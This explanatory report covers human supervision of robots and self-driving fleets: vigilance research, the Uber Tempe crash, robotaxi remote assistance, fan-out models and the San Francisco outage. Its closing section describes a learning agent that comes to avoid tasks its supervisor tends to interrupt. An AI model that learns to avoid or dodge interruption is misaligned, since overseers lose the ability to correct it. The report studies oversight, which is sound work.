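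A supervisor's task is harder than a radiologist's in that there is less time to notice a problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas the signals in vigilance experiments disappear. If a toddler is in a robot's path, the supervisor has a few seconds at most.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. It used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion (c), which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target.

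d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If a supervisor catches 90% of dangerous moments and reacts to 10% of harmless ones, d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. If c rises to 0.75 and d′ stays the same, the supervisor catches 70% of dangerous moments and reacts to 2% of harmless ones.

Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

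Wanting more evidence for a rare event is reasonable up to a point. If correct decisions cost nothing, the criterion that minimises the total cost of mistakes is:

c = ln(β) / d′

β = (harmless moments / dangerous moments) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed danger)

If one moment in 1,000 is dangerous and a missed danger is as bad as a needless stop, β is 999. With the best criterion, the supervisor in the example would then catch only about 8% of dangers. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, β is almost exactly 1, and the supervisor should go back to catching 90%. A supervisor who has to justify every stop to a manager may greatly underestimate how much worse a missed danger is.

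Feedback also affects the criterion, which rose more in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard study in which rarity made people reluctant to report hazards, but only when they received such feedback. Many laboratory results may therefore overstate the problem for jobs where feedback is scarce. Robot supervisors probably fall in between, because nobody marks their decisions, but they learn from every quiet hour that they were right to do nothing.

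Researchers still dispute why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a company will gain more by keeping the supervisor's attention on the robot than by changing the consequences the supervisor faces for stopping it.

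### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving software. One operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

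The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It could not predict that somebody would cross the road outside a crosswalk unless it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving towards the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
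|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision, suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
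| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her. Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take harder braking than the software allowed, and it gave the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within that limit could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software would not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

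Account records show that the operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no activity.

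An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. The investigators estimated that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and a driver who is already watching needs about 1.5 seconds to react.

Uber had also removed other safeguards. The Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own results and assume perfect sensors, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the braking either avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

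Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat of Uber's test cars and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver, who used a tablet, so that it could put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor affiliated with General Motors, used two people. The Board saw the second operator as another person keeping watch and a reminder to the driver of her duties.

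Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

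The Board called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The cases of the 18 other operators suggest that the job itself made looking away tempting, although watching television at work is arguably misconduct, and Mackworth's participants at least tried to see the pointer. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could still respond to an alarm, but she had stopped looking for dangers that came without one.

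### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee called a safety monitor riding in each car. Companies must report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. From those filings, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counted 14 crashes by January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries.

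The trade site Electrek estimated that the cars had covered about 800,000 miles by then, or 57,000 miles per crash. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor crash per 229,000 miles for an average American driver. The comparison is rough because one of the 14 crashes involved a bus and a stationary robotaxi, and with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The figures also describe the car and monitor together. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented, so the filings cannot show how well the monitors watched.

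Two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving and a monitor sat in the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* gives details that Tesla had previously kept out of public filings. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator accelerated, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Neither car had passengers. The published descriptions do not explain why the monitors failed to prevent these crashes, but each monitor may have assumed that the remote operator was in control.

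In January 2026, Tesla started giving some robotaxi rides in Austin with no monitor in the car, and videos appeared to show other Teslas following those cars. A person in a following car can see the surrounding traffic well but has a poor view of whatever is directly in front of the robotaxi. They also depend on a radio link to stop it.

Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla had filed four more crash reports by July, one of which NHTSA's records class as a remote-operator collision. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September filing from Dallas. A car carrying two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one rider reported seeking medical care. The summary does not mention a monitor.

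Tesla then launched a service with the Cybercab, a vehicle it built for driverless use. About two months later, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) put its crashes at eight. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary from late November, argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven and counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest filings. To learn whether removing the monitors made the service more dangerous, regulators would need the miles driven with and without them on similar roads and the severity of each crash.

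### Do better robots make supervision worse?

Bainbridge's argument is not a reason to avoid improving a robot, because a more reliable robot can be safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of dangerous events. Suppose a company improves its robot so that dangerous events fall from one every 10 hours to one every 1,000. The supervisor grows bored and now catches 60% of them, down from 90%. The number missed still falls from 10 to 0.4 per 1,000 hours.

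| | Old robot | Improved robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events per hour | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Share the supervisor catches | 90% | 60% |
| Harmful events per hour | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Hours of watching per harm prevented | 11 | about 1,670 |

People are 25 times safer around the new robot than around the old one, even though the supervisor has become worse at the job. Better software accounts for almost all of the improvement. The supervisor now provides a smaller share of the protection, preventing six harms in every 10,000 hours, compared with nine in every 100 hours with the old robot.

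The result depends on how much the robot improves. Total harm falls only if:

old rate of dangerous events / new rate > share missed now / share missed before

In the example, the supervisor used to miss 10% of dangerous events and now misses 40%, so the robot has to become more than four times safer to make up for it. If dangerous events had fallen only to one every 30 hours, somebody would be harmed every 75 hours, compared with every 100 before the improvement. A moderately reliable robot may therefore be the most dangerous kind, because it seldom fails but still fails often enough to need a good supervisor.

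Two other changes could cancel the gain. A company that trusts its improved robot might put 25 times as many into homes, which would leave the total number of harms the same. Engineers tend to fix the common, familiar failures first, so the remaining ones may be stranger and harder for the supervisor to recognise.

Harmful events would still be two and a half times as frequent if the improved robot had no supervisor. But a company that assumes its supervisor still catches 90% will expect only a quarter of the harm that occurs. It needs to measure the supervisor's catch rate again whenever the robot improves.

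### Keeping a supervisor attentive

After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. It had previously allowed up to ten hours of driving. This was surely an improvement, but Mackworth's participants lost efficiency after only half an hour. Remote supervisors could change places every half hour more easily than people in cars. Dangers would still be rare, however, since one that occurs once in 1,000 hours is as rare in the first minute of a shift as in the last.

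Uber also went back to two people per car. If each person independently catches 60% of dangers, together they catch 84%, but if the second catches only a quarter of what the first misses, together they catch 70%. Laboratory evidence on adding a second person is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher helped people miss fewer rare targets and another in which it did not. Two supervisors are less likely to miss the same dangers if they have different views of the scene and neither knows what the other has decided.

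Gaze monitoring would have addressed the distraction in Tempe more directly. Uber's later system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The operator in Tempe looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, seven of them for at least three seconds, so the chime would probably have sounded repeatedly. But a person can look straight at a danger without recognising it. Participants in an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues missed 32% of rare targets under ordinary conditions, and in almost half of those misses their eyes had landed on the target. Earlier researchers had used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not yet examined, but this did not reduce misses.

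Planted test events have better experimental support. Airports use them by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested a simple version in which students looked for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 pictures with planted targets to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the unplanted targets, with no increase in false alarms. In their eye-tracking experiment, with two kinds of target, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

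When the students were looking for two letters but only one was ever planted, they got no better at finding the other. Similarly, a supervisor who regularly sees staged videos of plastic bowls on hot hobs will probably get better at spotting that hazard, but may still miss a robot pouring bleach into a cup. Planted events would therefore help least with dangers that nobody has thought of.

False alarms could also be a problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for a robot that can stop safely.

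Planted events can measure how often supervisors notice problems, even if they don't improve attention. If a supervisor catches 60 out of 100, their true detection rate for that kind of event is probably between 50% and 70%. A company could show the events to remote supervisors as recorded video, provided that pressing the stop button during a test does not halt a real robot.

Rewards may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried different rewards, although a target's frequency had more influence than its reward. A company could pay supervisors a bonus for justified stops, but it would have to avoid penalising reasonable stops that turned out to be unnecessary.

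Endsley and Kiris's experiment gives some support for giving supervisors active work, since people who kept part of the decision-making stayed more aware. The work has to concern the robot they are guarding, because competing tasks encourage complacency. Even relevant work can distract, as when Uber's only operator had to look away from the road to record unusual events on a tablet. Approving a robot's proposed actions, as the supervisor did in the English primary schools, keeps the person's attention on what the robot is about to do. Driving the robot for part of each shift would also maintain the skill that Bainbridge worried supervisors would lose. Both practices take up working time that the company bought the robot to save.

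## How many robots can one person supervise?

A company can recover that working time by giving each supervisor more robots. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Fan-out depends on how long each robot can work without help, how long the person takes to help it, and how often several robots need help at once.

### Neglect tolerance and interaction time

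A robot usually does worse the longer its supervisor is busy elsewhere. In *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003) used the term "neglect tolerance" for the time a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below what the job requires. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs, after coming back, to see what the robot is doing and get it working well again.

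Goodrich and colleagues had 32 students guide simulated robots to a series of goals. After attending to one robot, a student left it for up to 40 seconds to deal with a second robot or do sums. A robot under joystick control had almost no neglect tolerance and stopped within about half a second, because the students had to let go of the joystick to do anything else. A robot that had been told which way to turn at the next junction, or given a route of waypoints, kept going for longer, though its performance fell with time and was worse in cluttered surroundings. The joystick produced the best performance in nearly every setting while the student was using it, but it left no time for a second robot.

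Fan-out follows from the two times. In each cycle, a robot works alone for the neglect tolerance NT and then takes up the person's time for the interaction time IT. The person is busy with that robot for IT out of every NT + IT, so the number of robots that fit is:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed estimating fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, from how long a robot works acceptably on its own and how long it then needs attention. Jacob Crandall and colleagues later divided the first time by the second and added one. If a cleaning robot works acceptably for 10 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise 10 / 1 + 1 = 11 robots.

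In the ThriftyDAgger experiment, three robots took up 58% of each participant's time, or about 19% per robot. At that rate, one person could have managed roughly five robots at most, with no time left for the card game.

The answer depends on what counts as acceptable performance. The hypothetical household robot that starts one dangerous event per 1,000 hours could vacuum well for weeks with nobody watching, but its neglect tolerance for safety drops to a second or two once a toddler crawls into its path. Fan-out therefore estimates how many robots one person can keep productive, and the number they can keep safe may be much smaller.

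### Waiting and catching up

The simple formula assumes that the robots take turns. In practice, two may need help at the same moment, and the person may have lost track of both. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied people supervising several unmanned vehicles, added these delays:

FO = NT / (IT + WT_queue + WT_awareness) + 1

WT_queue is the time a robot waits while the person helps another. WT_awareness is the extra time it waits because the person has lost track of what the robot is doing. If the cleaning robot waits half a minute in the queue and loses another minute to poor awareness, fan-out falls from 11 to 10 / 2.5 + 1 = 5. In a 2008 study by Cummings and Mitchell, including these delays cut the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67%, mainly because of lost awareness.

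Both delays grow as a company adds robots. A company that measures them with three robots per person can't assume the same values for thirty.

Robots that call for help can also get in each other's way. Goodrich and colleagues describe two robots that each want to reach a goal quickly and can choose how much of one supervisor's attention to demand. In a simplified version on a grid, the number of steps each robot needed was:

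| | Second robot demands a lot | Second robot demands less |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot demands a lot** | 16 each | First 7, second 19 |
| **First robot demands less** | First 19, second 7 | 11 each |

Each robot reaches its destination sooner by demanding a lot of the supervisor's attention, whatever the other does. But when both do this, they take 16 steps when they could have taken 11. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties' individually sensible choices leave both worse off. A rule for when to call the supervisor that works well for one robot may work badly for a fleet, unless there is a way to prioritize calls.

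### Fleet-DAgger's queue for human help

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses software to decide which robots get human help. A fleet has N robots and a much smaller number M of people, each of whom can help one robot at a time. All the robots run the same policy, so a correction to one can improve the whole fleet.

At every step, the software gives each robot a priority score and ranks the fleet by it. A person resetting a robot, for instance by standing it up after a fall, finishes before moving to another. A person driving a robot stays with it for a minimum time, to prevent constant switching, and stays longer if it still ranks high. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-ranked robot that has no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if people are idle.

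The researchers' own ranking, C.U.R., gives top priority to robots that have already failed and can't continue ("constraint"), followed by robots in unfamiliar situations ("uncertainty") and robots that seem likely to fail soon ("risk"). At the start of training, the software leaves failed robots where they fell for a while and has people drive a few of the others, because those demonstrations improve the policy faster than repeatedly standing up robots that cannot yet walk. This works when the supervisor's job is to teach, but a supervisor responsible for safety could not leave a robot lying on a kitchen floor for that reason, because it might have fallen on someone.

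The measure of success is the return on human effort:

ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Strictly, it is the expected value of this quantity. In the experiments, a robot earned a reward of 1 for each completed task, and the researchers counted human time in units of 100 time steps. Suppose 10 people supervise 100 robots that complete 4,000 tasks with 199 units of help. The return is 0.1 × 4,000 / 200 = 2. If the robots learn to complete the same tasks with 99 units of help, the return doubles to 4.

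Like ThriftyDAgger's risk score, this formula does not account for harm. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising failures as another possible goal for safety-critical work but did not optimise for it.

The simulation had 100 robots and 10 supervisors, and it covered three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. C.U.R. completed more tasks than every other method tested, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. On the cube task, it had the highest return even though its robots dropped the cube most often, so a manager could not have detected the extra drops from the return alone.

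In a physical trial, two people working over the internet supervised four robot arms that pushed a small block to a target. C.U.R. again did best, but only by a small margin. The researchers suspect that the human supervisors were less consistent than the simulated ones. If two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, and the software then wrongly treats this variation as a sign that the robot needs help.

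The researchers chose the ratio of ten robots to one supervisor, so it isn't evidence of how many robots a person can manage. The simulated supervisors were neural networks that always knew what every robot was doing and could switch between robots instantly, which removed the delay from lost awareness that Cummings and Mitchell had found so damaging. The physical trial used real people, but each supervised only two robots.

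Later work has mostly focused on helping robots learn more from each human action. *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets* (Hoque, 2024) presents a way for a fleet to learn from several people who do the same task differently, which addresses the problem in the block-pushing trial. The thesis also describes IntervenGen, a system that can turn 10 human interventions into 1,000 or more synthetic ones. This could greatly reduce the time people spend teaching, but it would help the guard less, because the synthetic interventions are variations on ten situations in which somebody noticed a problem.

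### Interventions the robot did not need

Supervisors also spend time on robots that are doing fine. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) studies one reason. A robot that can turn sharply may drive close to an obstacle before it swerves. A supervisor who thinks it turns slowly will expect a crash and step in, even though the robot has detected the obstacle and would have avoided it.

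In one model, the supervisor imagines a boundary around each obstacle and intervenes when a robot crosses it. To reduce needless interventions, the researchers propose learning this boundary from the supervisor's past interventions and making the robot turn before reaching it. A robot that still crosses the boundary must have failed to detect the obstacle, so the supervisor is right to step in. The researchers prove this for an idealised supervisor who always uses the same boundary and never puts it too close to the obstacle. A real supervisor's boundary varies, so some needless interventions would remain.

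Twelve people took part in the experiment. Each first drove a simulated robot for a minute, then watched robots head towards an obstacle and chose when to intervene. The software used these choices to estimate the person's boundary. The participants then supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles on it. The robots detected an obstacle 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the person had to remove the obstacle to prevent a crash. Participants lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash.

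| How the robots avoided obstacles | Needless interventions per trial |
|---|---|
| Turned as late as they safely could | 12.54 |
| Turned at the supervisor's estimated boundary | 7.31 |
| Gave every obstacle a wide berth | 4.68 |

Both changes clearly helped, but the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. A company could probably get much of the benefit by making its robots keep further from things, without modelling anybody's beliefs, though their routes would be longer. The participants did not report significantly more trust in robots that followed their estimated boundary, and the study did not show conclusively that the team as a whole performed better.

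The experiment covers only supervisors who misjudge by intervening too early. McPherson and colleagues excluded people whose estimated boundary was too close to the obstacles, and who would therefore have intervened too late. Intervening too late is more dangerous because the robot can crash even if the supervisor was watching it the whole time, whereas intervening too early wastes attention that another robot may need.

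### What robotaxi companies report

The largest ratios in daily use come from robotaxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Roughly half of the agents worked in the Philippines, according to Futurism, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A smaller US team handles crashes and emergency services. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle, so fewer than 70 people could get a stuck car off the road.

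The Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, according to Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish trade magazine citing a newsletter's account of the company's earnings call. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had only three vehicles per operator. Pony AI, another Chinese company, had 20. These figures are second-hand, and the companies may not count operators in the same way. Still, the difference between 40 and 3 within one company suggests that a ratio achieved in one place does not reliably predict the ratio in another.

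Waymo's agents only answer calls. Waymo says that they do not continuously monitor vehicles, and that the software can use or reject their advice. The ratio of 43 cars per agent is therefore not evidence that one person can watch 43 cars. An agent who tried would have about 1.4 seconds per minute for each car. Giving every car its own watcher around the clock would take 3,000 people on duty at all times, which would require about 12,600 employees working 40 hours a week.

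The agent's role in a collision in Santa Monica, California, was typical of this arrangement. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries. The car was responsible for preventing the collision, and according to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

Companies mostly keep secret how often their cars request human help. In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often this happens. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Tesla argued that the answer would reveal trade secrets. According to Futurism, Cummings, now a professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies have an incentive to hide how much their cars depend on people.

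Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the average help per ride. Seventy agents provide about 11,800 hours of work a week, and the fleet provides more than 400,000 rides in that time. If the agents were always busy, they could give each ride at most about 1.8 minutes of help on average. The true figure must be lower, because cars would have to wait if agents were always busy. This is consistent with Waymo's claim that the cars mostly drive themselves, but also with agents answering a short question on every ride.

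In a letter to Markey quoted by Futurism, Tesla says its remote operators may do more than advise. In rare cases, when everything else has failed, they may take direct control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. An operator who is driving one car can't help another, so during that time the ratio is one operator to one car.

The speed limit is a sensible precaution, but delays can still do harm at 10 miles per hour. Tesla gave Markey no figures for the delay on its link. Motional, another of the seven companies, reported average delays of 0.3 seconds from car to operator and 0.08 seconds back. With those delays, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking, a car at 10 miles per hour travels almost 10 metres after an obstacle appears before it stops. The remotely driven Tesla that hit a construction barricade was moving at less than 10 miles per hour.

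### What happens when the calls triple

The number of agents that a fleet needs depends on the calls they receive:

share of time busy = (calls per hour × minutes per call) / (60 × agents)

The real call rates are secret, so the ones here are invented. If each of 3,000 cars calls once an hour and each call takes one minute, 70 agents spend 3,000 of their 4,200 available minutes per hour on calls, or 71%. If calls arrive at random, fewer than one in 100 would have to wait for a free agent.

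If the cars call independently of each other, chance alone will rarely make the hourly total differ from 3,000 by more than about 110 calls. Call volume is more predictable for a large fleet than for a small one, which is why a company can run a large fleet with so few people. Calls can triple only if something affects many cars at once.

Suppose that happens. The cars now make 9,000 calls an hour, the agents can answer 4,200, and the backlog starts to grow by 4,800 an hour. It doesn't grow at that rate for long, because a car that is already waiting places no new calls. If r is the number of calls per hour from each car that is still moving, the number of stopped cars settles where new calls match the agents' capacity:

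r × (3,000 − stopped cars) = 4,200

| Calls per hour from each moving car | Stopped cars | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50 | almost none |
| 2 | 900 | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 1,600 | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 2,300 | 32 minutes |

At three calls an hour, about 1,000 cars would have stopped after 20 minutes and 1,500 after an hour. The steepest increase comes earlier, when calls double from one an hour to two. That multiplies the number of stopped cars by about 18, because the agents go from being 71% busy to having more work than they can do. An average ratio such as 43 to 1 doesn't reflect this, since it is the same on a quiet afternoon and during a surge.

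Hiring enough people for the surge would be expensive. Answering 9,000 calls an hour takes at least 150 agents, more than half of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to a Waymo filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But sometimes the software sends a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

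At first this worked. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing, as The Voice of San Francisco reports, that the cars got through the early stages without many problems, but that the scale of the blackout became a challenge as it lasted into the evening. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges a concentrated spike in requests and a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to Waymo data that Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports from the hearing. (The match with the 1,600 cars in the example is a coincidence. The city's figure counts stops over the whole outage, and one car could make several.)

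Stopping is usually safe for one car, but many stopped cars can block a city. Video from the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed on the Stanford CIS website that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, somebody has to move the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

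The surge also delayed people who urgently needed to reach Waymo. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge of requests, according to a summary of the hearing by the county's transportation authority, the SFCTA. A company could assign some staff only to the hotline so that a surge of routine questions doesn't delay emergency crews.

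Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A car that loses its connection is as stuck as one waiting for a busy agent, and hiring more agents doesn't help. It is unclear how many of the stops were caused by lost connections. An earthquake would probably cause both problems at once, because more cars would need help while fewer could connect to an agent.

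Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since each car did roughly what its designers intended. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller and had not yet adapted them to the larger fleet.

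Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, because the cars will presumably send fewer requests, but it removes a human check that the company once thought worthwhile. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often the agents used to answer "no", which Waymo can find out from its own logs. If they approved almost every request, the check mostly added delay. But if they stopped even one car in 500 from pulling out in front of somebody, 7,000 crossings without the check would mean 14 dangerous ones.

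A faulty update, like a power cut, can make many robots call for help at the same time. The robots in a fleet usually run the same policy, so all of them may call at once or, worse, fail in the same way without calling. A company can limit this risk by sending each update to a few dozen robots first and watching them closely for some days. That takes extra supervisors, but only for a small part of the fleet.

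### A wrong answer in Austin

Even an agent who answers at once can be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

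The robot-gated arrangement worked as intended until the last step, the human's answer. The car stopped in a safe place, detected its own uncertainty and sent the supervisor the right question. If nobody had answered, the car would have stayed there and the children would have been safer.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this case casts doubt on the claim. The claim is also doubtful more generally, because the software requests human help when it can't determine something itself, such as whether the bus has active signals. It may reject advice to drive into a wall that its sensors can detect, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a question it couldn't settle, which is when the human answer matters most.

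The senator's office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection played a part. The NTSB had not determined the cause. The agent was in Michigan, so this was not a case of overseas staff unfamiliar with American roads. A delay of a fraction of a second seems an unlikely explanation, since the car was stopped and the signals stayed on. The agent may have had a poor view or been hurrying. Other cars were passing the bus, which could have made it look as if the signals were off.

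Human error was only part of the problem with school buses. The Austin school district had reported several other cases of Waymos passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified the federal regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, which shows how far one fault can spread in a fleet. The human's wrong answer came a month after that notice. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB then began to look into another case, from 25 March 2026.

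Even careful agents will give some wrong answers when they handle many calls. If they are wrong about 1% of the time, the hypothetical fleet with 3,000 calls an hour will receive about 30 wrong answers an hour. Most will only delay a car or send it down a slower street.

For dangerous calls, a company could require two agents to agree before a stopped car moves off, although two people looking at the same pictures may make the same mistake. Checking every call twice would give the 70 agents 43% more work than they can do. If the rule covered only one call in ten, such as those about school buses and people in the road, the agents would be busy 79% of the time instead of 71%. In a surge like San Francisco's, even this limited rule would lengthen the queue, and the company would have to decide in advance whether a car that gets only one answer should stay where it is.

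## Does being interrupted change what the robot learns?

When a supervisor stops a robot that learns from experience, the stop becomes part of what it learns from. Researchers sometimes use this deliberately, penalising a program for actions that its supervisor or a blocker vetoes. But a stop that the supervisor meant only as a precaution may teach the robot the wrong lesson.

### The robot that stayed indoors

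*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time. When the robot is out in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing.

A trip outside therefore gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. If the robot learns from these averages, it will stay indoors even on dry days. The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to neglect its more important job. If the person interrupts a share p of trips, the average reward for a trip is 1 − p, so the robot will stop going out once p exceeds 0.4.

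Some of what a robot learns from interruptions is useful. If it could see the rain from the door, it might learn to go out only in dry weather. The bias appears when the robot can't tell in advance which trips the person will interrupt.

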